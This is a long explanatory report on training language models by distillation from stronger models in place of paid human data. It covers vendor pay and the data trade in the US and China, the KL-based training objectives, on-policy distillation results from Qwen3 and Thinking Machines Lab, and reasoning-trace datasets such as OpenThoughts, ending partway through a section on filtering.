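# Distillation from stronger AI models as a substitute for human data

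## What human data is, and how a stronger model can stand in for it

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another. The original technique, from 2015, trained a small network to imitate the output probabilities of a large one. In *Lecture 7* of his online course on language-model training, Lambert distinguishes that technical sense from today's everyday one, which is training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use distillation in this everyday sense partly to spend less on human labor.

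Training a chatbot requires examples of good answers and judgments about which answers are good. When developers trained the first chatbots, they could get these reliably only by paying people. Human data is the material that people are paid to make for training: worked answers, comparisons between answers, grading criteria, and tasks with a way to check the result. Models could not supply material like this until about 2023. Lambert puts the threshold at GPT-4, which OpenAI released that year, because its predecessor, GPT-3.5, was too unreliable to write or grade training answers.

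### What people supply at each stage of training

Training starts with pretraining, in which the developer gathers an enormous body of text and code, much of it from the web, and trains the model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). People wrote nearly all of this text, but hardly any of them wrote it for an AI developer, so this report does not count it as human data. The text covers some fields much better than others. *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier*, an essay that traces gaps in models' abilities to gaps in their data, counts 28 million public software repositories, with more than a billion recorded changes a year. There is no comparable record of the choices lawyers make while revising contracts.

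Midtraining comes next and uses a smaller, more carefully chosen set of data. For mathematics, developers searched the web for university exercises and crawled some sites a second time to avoid missing good pages. For its Qwen2.5-Math model, the Chinese company Alibaba collected up to a trillion tokens of mathematical text and added synthetic text, which is text written by another model.

Substantial paid work begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to predict the next token of chosen example answers, called demonstrations. ifeng's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language feature on the people who write them, follows Katya, a writer who had lost her job in content marketing to AI. She joined a project where several hundred contractors invented questions that a user might ask a chatbot, wrote an ideal answer to each, and listed in detail what made the answer ideal.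 A single task took hours, and other workers later reviewed it. Nobody told her whose model she was training, and the project stopped after she had worked on it for two days.

In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts and receives scores for them. In the older form, people compare several of the model's answers and pick the best, and the developer trains the model towards the kind of answer they prefer. The newer form, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, replaces the human judge with an automatic check. This suits software because a computer can run the code to test whether it works. There is no such test for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so developers have paid professionals to write rubrics, which list the conditions that a good piece of work must meet. A grading model can then apply them.

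At this last stage, a vendor delivers something closer to a small piece of software than to a text. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a report on the data companies, breaks the product into a task, an environment in which the model can act, and a verifier that scores the result. In one of its examples, a boss writes only that he would like to go to Shanghai next week to meet someone. To arrange the trip, the model has to find out from chats, calendar and email who the person is and when both are free. The vendor therefore has to build a mock company with a working mailbox, calendar and booking system, which must react to whatever the model does and reset before the next attempt. Experts then have to define what counts as a well-arranged trip. Some tasks need forty or fifty rubric items, and a few need more than a hundred. Vendors also buy the records of bankrupt companies to fill these environments,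 and one vendor, Humanlaya, wants firms that had about a hundred staff at their peak.

### What the work costs, and who sells it

Pay varies enormously. AITraining.jobs' job board, *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, showed a median of $50 an hour across 3,262 advertised rates on 5 December 2026, with a typical range of $35 to $150. For roles open to US residents, the same site's pay comparison, *The AI Training Rate Card*, gives a median of $90 in mathematics and science. Platform medians in law, medicine and finance range from $24 to $300. In October, recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys up to $400 an hour and specialists in condensed matter physics $170, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, found that some workers who draw boxes around objects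 in images are paid as little as A$6 a day. The advertised figures are only offers and don't measure how many hours of work anyone gets.

The developer pays more than the worker receives. Mercor, one of the largest vendors, claims to pay its contractors an average of $86 an hour (Fortune, 2026), and Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, puts the contractors' share of Mercor's gross revenue at 60 to 70 per cent. On those numbers, an average hour of expert work costs the developer roughly $123 to $143.

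Prices per item are harder to find. Lambert estimates that one human preference judgment costs $1 to $10 or more, while the same judgment from a model costs less than a cent. In China, Huxiu's sources quote 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $140 to $430, at seven yuan to the dollar) for a single record of a user working through a task, and around 10,000 yuan for a workplace record that includes every operation. Ten thousand of the cheaper records would cost 10 to 30 million yuan.

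Accounts of this trade focus on three American companies. Scale AI is the best known, and was worth more than $29 billion when Meta invested in it in 2025. Surge AI took in about $1.2 billion in 2024, and its founder says it has been profitable almost from its first day. Contrary Research reports that Surge has more than a million labellers and experts and has worked on Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Mercor started in 2023 as a recruitment site for engineers and changed its business after AI developers kept asking it for experts. It hired 30,000 contractors in 2025. These vendors make some datasets exclusively for one buyer, who helps design them. They sell others to several customers, which spreads the cost of the experts' time.

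### One problem, two teachers

A developer might want its model to learn from a worked solution to a small mathematics problem, such as finding the last two digits of 7 to the power 2026.

A lab can pay a mathematician to work out the last two digits of 7 to the power 2026. She notes that 7 to the fourth power is 2401, which ends in 01, so the last two digits repeat every four powers. Dividing 2026 by 4 leaves a remainder of 2, so the answer is 7 squared, or 49. If writing and checking this takes her twenty minutes, it costs $30 at the median rate for mathematics and science, and perhaps $43 to $50 including the vendor's share.

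The developer can instead give the problem to a stronger model, called the teacher. The model that will train on its answer is the student. Before answering, the teacher writes a reasoning trace, the step-by-step text that leads to its final answer. In the trace, it might list the endings 07, 49, 43 and 01, note that the next power ends in 07 again, and work out the remainder. It might then check the answer another way, by noting that 7 to the power 2024 ends in 01 and that multiplying by 49 gives an ending of 49. The trace will probably be wordier than the mathematician's solution and may contain a false start. At an illustrative price of $20 per million tokens, a thousand-token trace costs two cents.

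The student trains on the trace by predicting the next token, exactly as it would have trained on the mathematician's text. The developer no longer needs the mathematician to write the solution. Someone still has to pose the problem, though a strong model can write new problems from a few samples, and someone or something has to catch the teacher's mistakes. That is easy here, because a one-line program can compute the answer and discard any trace that ends in a different number. No such program exists for a legal memo, so a student trained on the teacher's memos learns their errors too.

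Models can replace some kinds of human data better than others. Lambert judges that they have largely replaced people for writing demonstrations, and that at scale they do it better than most human writers. For preference judgments the picture is mixed. Academic studies find that models' judgments work about as well as people's, yet frontier developers still guard their human judgments as a competitive advantage. He passes on a rule of thumb that may explain some of this, which is that human judgments are noisy but have little systematic bias, while a model's are consistent but have systematic biases that the student absorbs. People are also still needed for benchmarks and their reference answers.

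### China's missing data industry

The developers that outsiders most often accuse of distilling are Chinese, and one explanation is that they had nobody to buy human data from. According to the newsletter Interconnected, whose writer visited most of the leading Chinese developers in 2026, China has "no full-fledged data industry" and no counterpart to Scale, Surge or Mercor. One team tried local vendors but gave up because the quality was poor. The writer uses this shortage to explain why Anthropic, in February 2026, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in particular of distilling its models. Those three are independent companies, while Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent can draw on usage data from their other businesses and so have less need to distill.

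That observation is already partly out of date. China has plenty of people who label data. Sixth Tone describes workers who draw boxes around cars and potholes in photographs and score chatbot conversations. China lacked companies that organise lawyers, financiers and scientists, but these are now appearing, six months to a year behind their American counterparts by Huxiu's estimate. UniPat, founded in late 2025, was negotiating in September 2026 for about $300 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion. Alibaba and ByteDance run platforms that pay professionals 100 to 500 yuan per task, according to Novaknown's *China’s Professionals Are Moonlighting for Their Replacements* (2026), and in June the National Data Administration called for more industry experts to take part in such work. The sums are still small. The Information's *Why China’s Answer to Surge AI Got a $1 Billion Valuation* puts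 that company's orders at $30 million.

Chinese developers can also buy human data from American companies. The six largest developers spend about $500 million a year with US data-labelling firms, according to a Forbes estimate reported in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*. That is less than half of Surge's 2024 revenue, but the trade is large enough that *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) urges the US government to stop it under existing law.

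The pattern of buyers fits the newsletter's account fairly well. One vendor told Huxiu that ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba all bought more outside data in 2026, while Moonshot rarely buys and MiniMax has only recently begun to. DeepSeek fits less well, since it has a dedicated data-purchasing post. One vendor's word is weak evidence, but it suggests that price and convenience matter at least as much as any shortage of experts. Interconnected expects the gap to close, because selling data is a low-margin business with few barriers to entry.

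### Followers and frontier developers

In broad terms, the trade in training data forms a chain. Frontier developers, whose best models are at or near the highest capability anywhere, distil from people through data vendors such as Scale, Surge and Mercor. Followers, who can query or download a model stronger than their own, distil from the frontier developers and from one another. On this view, both groups do much the same thing with different teachers, and followers choose a model over a human expert because it is far cheaper and nearly as good.

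The comparison between human and model teachers holds best for demonstrations, where both provide text to imitate. It is weaker for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the model trains on its own attempts and the people who build the environment and the verifier give it nothing to copy. Human experts can also teach things no model yet knows. A frontier developer that finds its model weak at tax law, for example, can hire tax lawyers, while a follower that relies on a stronger model can get demonstrations only of what that model can already do.

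Distillation raises two questions, and evidence on one does not settle the other. The first is whether it spares a trailing developer the cost of human data. *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* argues emphatically that it does, because anyone who can query the finished model can generate a cheap version of the data, however much the original cost. The essay concludes that no developer that sells access to its best model stays ahead for long. Its main example is ChatGPT, which OpenAI built with a great deal of paid annotation. Conversations with ChatGPT turned up in other developers' training sets soon after its release.

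The second question is whether a developer with no stronger teacher model can do without new human input. A follower saves money on human data only if another developer has already paid for it, and at the frontier nobody has. A frontier developer that wants to do without people must therefore get the extra knowledge from another source, such as its own model working longer on a problem or a check that separates right answers from wrong ones.

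## How a student model learns from a teacher

A language model writes one token at a time, assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary and then picking one. A student can therefore learn from both the text a teacher writes and the probabilities behind each token. A developer can train the student to reproduce those probabilities, fine-tune it on the teacher's text, or let the student write while the teacher scores each token. The choice affects how well the student handles its own mistakes and whether the developer can use a teacher available only through an API, the interface through which companies sell access to their models.

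### Matching the teacher's probabilities

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, observed that the probabilities a classifier gives to wrong answers contain useful information. A good image classifier shown a picture of a BMW gives a tiny probability to "garbage truck" and a far smaller one to "carrot". These probabilities indicate which things look alike, which the human label "BMW" does not. A student trained to match all of them learns more from each example.

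The difficulty is that a confident teacher puts almost all its probability on one answer, and the rest are too close to zero to affect training. Hinton and his co-authors solved this with a setting called temperature. A network first computes a raw score z, called a logit, for each option, and then turns the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The temperature T is normally 1, and a higher value makes the probabilities more even. A teacher that gives three options probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 at temperature 1 gives them about 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20 at temperature 2.

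To distil, the developer runs an example through the teacher at a raised temperature to get the probabilities p, runs it through the student at the same temperature to get q, and adjusts the student to reduce the cross-entropy between them:

L = −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ

If the developer also knows the right answers, a second loss term with a smaller weight can train the student on those. The gradients from the teacher's probabilities shrink in proportion to 1/T², where T is the temperature, so the developer multiplies that part of the loss by T² to keep the two terms in balance. After training, the student goes back to temperature 1.

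On a standard test of handwritten digits, a large teacher network made 67 errors and a small student network made 146. The same student network made 74 when it was also trained to match the teacher's probabilities. The researchers then removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected a single number, the student's bias against predicting "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. Its only information about 3s came from the probabilities the teacher had assigned to "3" for images of other digits.

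### Forward and reverse KL divergence

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and it gives different answers depending on which set comes first. With p for the teacher and q for the student:

forward KL = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

reverse KL = Σᵢ qᵢ log(qᵢ / pᵢ)

Forward KL weights each token by its probability under the teacher, and reverse KL weights it by its probability under the student. The cross-entropy loss above equals forward KL plus a term that depends only on the teacher, so reducing one reduces the other.

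Suppose the teacher gives three possible next tokens 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. With natural logarithms, which give a result in units called nats:

forward KL = 0.7 ln(0.7/0.4) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.4) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) = 0.392 − 0.139 − 0.069 ≈ 0.184

reverse KL = 0.4 ln(0.4/0.7) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.2) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) = −0.224 + 0.277 + 0.139 ≈ 0.192

Forward and reverse KL are close here because the student already resembles the teacher. They differ more when the student cannot match the teacher's whole distribution. For example, a teacher might assign a probability of 0.49 to each of two sound ways to begin a solution and 0.02 to a third that leads nowhere. One student nearly always picks the first sound opening (0.96, 0.02, 0.02), while another has learned nothing and gives each opening one third. Forward KL is 1.24 for the first student and 0.32 for the second,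 so minimising it favours the second, which covers both sound openings. Reverse KL is 0.58 for the first and 0.68 for the second, so minimising it favours the student that has settled on one sound opening.

Forward KL penalises a student for neglecting anything the teacher might write. A small student that cannot copy everything spreads its probability widely, including over some bad tokens. Reverse KL instead penalises a student for writing what the teacher would not. *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* (2026) explains that reverse KL puts little direct pressure on the student to learn alternatives it never tries, a behaviour researchers call mode-seeking. This often suits a model that has to produce one good answer, but it makes the model's output less varied.

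### Training on text the teacher wrote

In a language model, the developer can apply the cross-entropy loss at every position of a text and add up the results. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, tried this on machine translation and then asked whether the student could learn from the teacher's whole sentences instead. In principle, that means matching the probability of every possible output y for an input x:

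L = −Σ P(y | x) log Q(y | x)

where P is the teacher's probability for the complete text and Q the student's. There are far too many possible sentences to add up. Kim and Rush replaced the sum with a single sentence ŷ, the best one they could find by searching the teacher's likeliest outputs:

L ≈ −log Q(ŷ | x)

The student trains with the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss, using text written by the teacher instead of a human. The developer runs the teacher on a set of inputs, saves its outputs, and trains the student on them.

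Training the student on the teacher's translations worked better than matching the teacher's probabilities word by word. On English-to-German translation, a student with 84 million parameters scored 14.7 without distillation on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, when it chose the most likely word at each step. Word-by-word matching raised the score to 15.4, and training on the teacher's translations raised it to 18.9. The teacher, with 221 million parameters, scored 17.7 using the same word-selection method and 19.5 using a slower search. Kim and Rush suggest that the student no longer used its limited capacity to model every acceptable translation. The student's most likely translation had an average probability of 16.9%, up from 0.9%.

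Developers who distil reasoning today usually sample the teacher's text at random rather than search for its most likely output. *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, points out that random samples give an unbiased estimate of the teacher's probabilities, so training on enough of them pursues the same objective as matching the probabilities directly. But the estimate is noisy, because the student sees only one sampled token at each position and needs many examples to learn what else the teacher might have written.

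### Why imitation errors compound

A student that trains on a teacher's text is learning off-policy, which means learning from text that another model produced. In use, it has to continue its own text. In the problem about 7 to the power 2026, a student might write the remainder as 1 instead of 2. A competent teacher's traces rarely or never contain this mistake, so the student has had little practice at noticing and correcting it, and will probably continue to the wrong answer, 07.

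*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classic analysis of this problem. A student imitates an expert for T steps, and ε is its chance of a mistake at each step, measured in situations the expert gets into. After one mistake, the student may face an unfamiliar situation and get every later step wrong. It has T chances to make that first mistake, and each can lead to up to T mistakes in total, so the expected number of mistakes can reach T²ε.

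If training instead brings the error rate down to ε in situations the student gets into, the student makes at most uTε extra mistakes over T steps. Here u is the most extra mistakes that one wrong step can lead to if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. For a thousand-token trace and an error rate of one in ten thousand, the first bound allows 100 mistakes and the second allows 0.1u. The improvement depends on u staying small, which it does when the expert can recover within a few steps. An expert can correct a wrong remainder in the next line, but can't recover a file after the student has deleted the only copy. In the worst case, u grows with T and the second bound is no better than the first.

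In DAgger, an algorithm built by Ross and colleagues, the student acts, the expert labels each situation the student reached with the action the expert would have taken, and the student trains again on all the labels collected so far. DAgger beat earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros.

It is debatable how far the quadratic bound applies to language models. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) derives the same growth for models distilled on a teacher's text, with the number of reasoning steps in place of T, but this too is a worst case. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) shows that the student's guarantee need not worsen with sequence length if the student minimises log loss, as supervised fine-tuning does. Log loss adds up over the whole sequence, so training on it controls the student's entire run and not only its average step.

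That result applies only to experts that always act the same way in the same situation, which a language model that samples its tokens does not. The bound also shrinks towards zero with more examples only if the student can copy the expert exactly, and a small model often cannot copy a large one. Compounding error is best seen as a risk that grows with output length and with the gap between the two models. Experimental results are consistent with this. *DistillLens* (2026), which proposes an off-policy method of its own, reports that on-policy methods score better than off-policy ones but usually train more slowly.

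### Letting the student write and the teacher score

On-policy distillation corrects the student on its own text. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) describes the difference from ordinary distillation as a change in which partial texts receive the teacher's attention. In Thinking Machines Lab's version, each round of training has four steps:

1. The student writes answers to a batch of problems.
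2. The teacher reads each answer and returns the probability it would have given to every token the student wrote.
3. For each token, the developer subtracts the logarithm of the student's probability from the logarithm of the teacher's.
4. A reinforcement learning update makes tokens with a positive score more likely and tokens with a negative score less likely.

The three-token example shows why this works. The teacher gives the first token a probability of 0.7 and the student gives it 0.4, so it scores ln 0.7 − ln 0.4, or about +0.56. Each of the other tokens scores about −0.69, because the student gives it twice the probability that the teacher does. The student picks the first token 40% of the time and one of the others 60% of the time, so its average score is −0.192, which is the negative of the reverse KL. Raising the average score therefore reduces the reverse KL.

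The student generates all the text and the teacher only evaluates it, which takes much less compute than generating it. In one of the article's examples, the student treats a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and ignores melting. The teacher gives the heaviest penalties to the words that begin each mistaken line of reasoning. It gives the wrong final answer almost no penalty because that answer follows from the preceding text.

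Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards also trains on the student's own attempts, but it gives each attempt only a single score. If the student gets the remainder wrong and answers 07, the verifier marks the answer wrong without identifying the remainder as the mistake. A pass-or-fail mark carries at most one bit of information, however long the attempt, whereas a teacher that scores each token returns a thousand numbers for a thousand-token attempt.

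Thinking Machines Lab trained a model on mathematics with reinforcement learning, then distilled the trained model into the original. Reinforcement learning took 70 updates, while distillation reached the same level in fewer than ten, with an estimated 50 to 100 times less compute. The comparison favors distillation because it leaves out the reinforcement learning needed to create the teacher. It still fits the situation of a developer learning from a competitor's model fairly well, since the competitor has already done that training.

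In a variant of the experiment, the student trained on only one problem, a limit from calculus. It attempted the problem 5,120 times, with the teacher scoring every token, and nearly matched the teacher on a separate mathematics test. The result is relevant to human data because developers pay people to write problems. Reinforcement learning on a single problem tends to make a model memorise the answer, while a teacher's scores carry information about how to reason in general. But the teacher and student were versions of the same model, which is close to the easiest case for distillation.

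In on-policy distillation, the teacher scores only what the student writes, so it cannot reinforce a useful step that the student never tries. Developers therefore usually fine-tune the student on text from the teacher first, which introduces the missing steps, and then switch to on-policy distillation.

The teacher's choice at an individual step can also be wrong. In *Validity-Calibrated Reasoning Distillation*, Saadi and Wang (2026) used a separate grading model to compare the next tokens proposed by a 1.5-billion-parameter student and its 7-billion-parameter teacher. The student's proposal was as good or better at 28.8% of decision points, though that figure includes ties and depends on a grading model no larger than the student. Still, when they adjusted the strength of each correction to the relative quality of the two proposals, the student's average score across mathematics tests was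 about two points higher than with the best competing method.

### What Qwen3 and Thinking Machines Lab measured

The most cited evidence for on-policy distillation comes from Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). Alibaba trained its two flagship models in four stages. For the smaller models, from 0.6 to 30 billion parameters, it replaced those stages with distillation from the flagships, first on text the flagships generated and then on-policy. To test the on-policy step, it took an 8-billion-parameter student that had completed the first step and continued its training in two ways.

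| Training of the 8-billion-parameter student | AIME'24 (competition mathematics) | GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on teacher text (starting point) | 55.0% | 55.6% | Not reported |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation, instead of reinforcement learning | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation produced higher scores than reinforcement learning with a tenth of the computing time. It also raised the share of AIME problems that the student solved at least once in 64 attempts, which reinforcement learning left unchanged. The saving in computing time is much stronger evidence for distillation than the gap in scores, because AIME'24 has only 30 problems and the 6.8-point gap amounts to about two of them.

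The 1,800 hours do not include training the teacher, which is where the human data was used. During the flagship models' training, people checked answers to problems that an earlier model kept failing, and human preference data was used to train a model that scored open-ended replies. The small students benefited from this work without it being repeated for them.

Thinking Machines Lab repeated the experiment with Qwen models and its own commercial training service. It fine-tuned a base model with 8 billion parameters on reasoning traces for 400,000 problems, which brought the model's score on AIME'24 to 60%. On-policy distillation then raised the score to 70% after about 77,000 problems with four attempts at each. The company extrapolated from its own results and estimated that fine-tuning alone would have needed about 2 million problems to reach 70%. On that estimate, fine-tuning alone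 would have taken 9 times as much compute as on-policy distillation if the traces already existed, and about 30 times as much if the developer had to generate them.

This supports Alibaba's result but doesn't fully confirm it, because the company never ran the 2-million-problem baseline and took its figure for reinforcement learning from Alibaba's report. A student that writes its own text takes longer over each example but needs far fewer of them, so the saving is consistent with the slower training that *DistillLens* reported.

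The method spread quickly. According to *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), an overview on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, developers used it in training DeepSeek-V4, GLM-5 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, among others, often to merge several specialist teachers into one model.

### What a follower can get through an API

Companies that sell access to closed models usually return the text but not the full probabilities behind it. Developers can still fine-tune a student on text from any model they can query. Matching the teacher's probabilities generally requires its weights, and the basic method also requires both models to divide text into the same tokens.

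On-policy distillation requires the teacher's probabilities for text that the student wrote. The lists of most likely tokens that some APIs might provide for their own answers would not be enough. Hugging Face's *distilling 100b models 40x faster with trl*, a guide to its training software, explains that when developers keep only a few tokens per position, forward KL needs the teacher's most likely tokens, while reverse KL needs the teacher's probabilities for the student's most likely tokens. An open-weight model can supply both, because anyone who downloads it can run it on any text.

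A follower may therefore have to choose between a stronger closed teacher that provides only text and a weaker open one that can score every token. The follower can also use the closed model to grade the student's attempts, but a single grade for a whole attempt gives the student as little information as reinforcement learning does.

Distillation is still possible with only the teacher's text, but it is more expensive. Thinking Machines Lab estimates that going from 60% to 70% would take another 1.6 million traces. If each trace were ten thousand tokens long and the teacher's output cost $20 per million tokens, the traces would cost $320,000. A company that trains large models could easily afford that, but a university group would struggle to.

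A student that has access to the teacher's probabilities needs only a small fraction of them. In *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation*, a study from NVIDIA, Ghita and Desai (2026) distilled a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters into one with 1.7 billion, using forward KL on a fixed set of reasoning traces. They compared students that learned from the teacher's probabilities for all 151,936 tokens in the vocabulary with students that learned from only the top 15 at each position, plus the markers that open and close the reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, students averaged 47.4% with the full vocabulary and 47.7% with the reduced set, which is no meaningful difference.

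For reasoning traces, most of the teacher's very small probabilities seem to be dispensable, because the teacher rarely spreads its probability over many tokens. Its top 15 tokens held at least 95% of the probability at 97.9% of positions. In the 2015 digit experiment, by contrast, much of the useful information lay in very small probabilities.

The cutoff varies between model families. In a test with NVIDIA's Nemotron models, students needed about 131 tokens per position, or 0.1% of the vocabulary. With 26 or fewer, they failed to write the marker that ends their reasoning. Every student in the main experiment, including those that learned from the full vocabulary, scored below the model it had started from. Ghita and Desai attribute the lower scores to the training texts. Their result shows that discarding most of the probabilities does no further harm, but not whether this holds when distillation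 improves the student.

Keeping only the top 15 probabilities saves storage for a developer who has the teacher's weights. Ghita and Desai stored them for about 900 million positions in 116 gigabytes, while the full set would take roughly 275 terabytes at two bytes per value. With the teacher's probabilities already on disk, each training step took 38% less time. The finding also matters to companies that sell access to closed models, because an API that returned just the top 15 probabilities for each token it generates might reveal nearly everything that this kind of distillation can use.

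## Training sets built from reasoning traces

Fine-tuning a student on a teacher's text requires only the text, so university groups tried it first. In March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out, a Stanford group made Alpaca by fine-tuning LLaMA, a model Meta had released to researchers, on 52,000 instructions and answers that an OpenAI model had written. Another group soon made Vicuna using about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. Neither group paid anyone to write demonstrations, and both models sounded a lot like ChatGPT.

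*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) found that imitation improved models' style, persona and ability to follow instructions, but did little for factual accuracy, coding or problem solving. Crowd workers who compared the answers had trouble seeing the difference. The paper concluded that a company could protect its lead by pretraining a stronger model, because imitation did not close that gap. It added that if two developers have equally good pretrained models, one can easily copy the other's manner without paying for its own fine-tuning data.

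By early 2025, teacher models were producing reasoning traces, which can run to thousands of tokens and include false starts, whereas in 2023 a model typically answered a mathematics problem in a few lines. A student model that learns to predict these traces gets practice at working through problems and, to some extent, at recovering from mistakes. In mathematics and programming, the developer can also check the final answer by computer. Student models had improved too. Alibaba had pretrained Qwen2.5 on far more mathematics and code than Meta had used for LLaMA, so Qwen2.5 had more ability for imitation to draw out.

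### DeepSeek-R1 and its students

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 and let anyone download the weights and read the full traces. According to the technical report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company avoided human-written reasoning at first. Its researchers suspected that human habits of reasoning would limit what the model tried, and that a model trained to copy human solutions could not surpass them. They relied mainly on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, but added a cold start of a few thousand conversational examples because the output of a version without one was hard to read. An earlier DeepSeek model also produced 66,000 preference pairs for training the model that scored helpfulness, judging each pair four times.

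Late in R1's training, DeepSeek assembled a set of examples for supervised fine-tuning. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) puts it at about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others, which covered skills such as writing and role-play. DeepSeek then fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on the same examples. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that these fine-tuned models did better than small models that DeepSeek had tried to train directly with reinforcement learning.

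Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that distilling R1 takes around 4 billion tokens, or about 5,000 per example. It also compares the students by size:

| Model | Parameters | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH (mathematics problems) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion active | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
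| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest Qwen student is much smaller than R1, which has 671 billion parameters in total but uses only 37 billion for each token. The student still scores within about seven points of R1 on AIME. Scores drop steeply for students below 14 billion parameters, except on MATH, which is too easy to separate the larger students.

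The R1 students had almost the opposite strengths and weaknesses to the imitation models of 2023. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) compares DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student with Alibaba's own chat version of Qwen2.5, which is the same size. The student scored 70.3% on the 2024 AIME, against 15.7% for the chat version. On AlpacaEval, where a grading model judges replies to ordinary requests, the student scored 26.2 and the chat version 81.9. DeepSeek's student had learned to solve problems without learning to write polished replies, presumably because three quarters of its training examples were about reasoning.

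### Collecting the questions

DeepSeek published the student models but not the 800,000 examples, so other groups set out to build similar public training sets. The most systematic effort was OpenThoughts, a collaboration between universities and companies. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 1,000 experiments on how to collect questions, choose a teacher, sample its answers and filter them. In most of these experiments, the team fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 31,600 examples and averaged its scores on eight tests of mathematics, code and science.

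The experiment began with 62 sources of questions: 27 for code, 21 for mathematics and 14 for science. R1 answered the questions from every source, so only the questions differed. The student trained on the best code source averaged 38.8 across the tests, compared with 21.6 for the worst.

Whether a person or a model had written the questions mattered much less. On the mathematics tests, students averaged 58.8 after training on a set of model-written questions and 58.5 after training on NuminaMath, a human-written set. The best science sources were physics questions from the Stack Exchange forums and questions that a model had extracted from organic chemistry textbooks. For code, the best sources were competition problems and programming puzzles from Stack Exchange. Developers can therefore avoid paying people to write questions in these fields, partly because forum users, textbook authors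 and competition organisers have already written so many.

In code, student models averaged 41.3 when their questions came from the two best sources and 36.4 when they came from the best sixteen. Each additional source was weaker than the ones already included, and the extra variety did not make up for that.

Someone still has to decide what the student should be good at. To test the effect of this choice, Ettinger and colleagues took 100,000 reasoning examples and added up to 100,000 from one other category at a time. Adding requests with precise requirements, such as a set format, raised the student's score from 35.7 to 70.4 on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows such instructions. Its score on MATH stayed at about 74.5. Other additions had wider benefits, but the researchers had to try them to find out.

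Collecting prompts has become a larger share of the work as the other steps have become cheaper. Lambert (2026), in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, says that a typical fine-tuning set has around a million prompts and that finding them is now often the hardest part.

### Sampling the teacher

At the next step, the teacher replaces the expert who would have written the worked solutions. It can also solve the same problem many times, which a developer would rarely pay experts to do. Guha and colleagues tried one, four and sixteen answers per question. Students trained on fewer questions with sixteen answers each did about as well as students trained on more questions with fewer answers each, and sometimes slightly better. The researchers chose sixteen because it let them build a much bigger set from the same questions. Their final set, OpenThoughts3, has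 1.2 million traces but only about 75,000 questions.

The model with the best test scores was not always the best teacher. R1 scored slightly higher than QwQ-32B, a smaller reasoning model from Alibaba, across twelve tests. Yet students averaged 44.2 when QwQ-32B answered the mathematics questions and 41.6 when R1 did. For code questions, the averages were 44.2 and 42.3. Anthropic's Claude 3.7, released in early 2025, was a weaker teacher than R1 in most comparisons. A developer therefore has to try several teachers, with a training run for each, instead of picking the one with the best scores.

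Guha and colleagues also searched a large web crawl for reasoning traces written by people, using a classifier trained to recognise text resembling R1's traces. The closest matches did not look much like a model's reasoning. Their example is a worked answer from a school algebra textbook, which goes straight to the solution. Model-written traces take the place of human demonstrations, but there was never much human text like them because people seldom write down every false start.

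### Filtering by difficulty, length and answer

The developer can filter at two points: before the teacher answers, to avoid paying for easy questions, and afterwards, to discard bad traces.

Small models filtered questions well enough that no expert had to rate them. For code, Guha and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to rate each question's difficulty and kept those it rated hardest. For mathematics and science, they kept the questions to which a small model gave the longest answers. In mathematics and code, these filters raised average scores by about four to six points compared with choosing questions at random.

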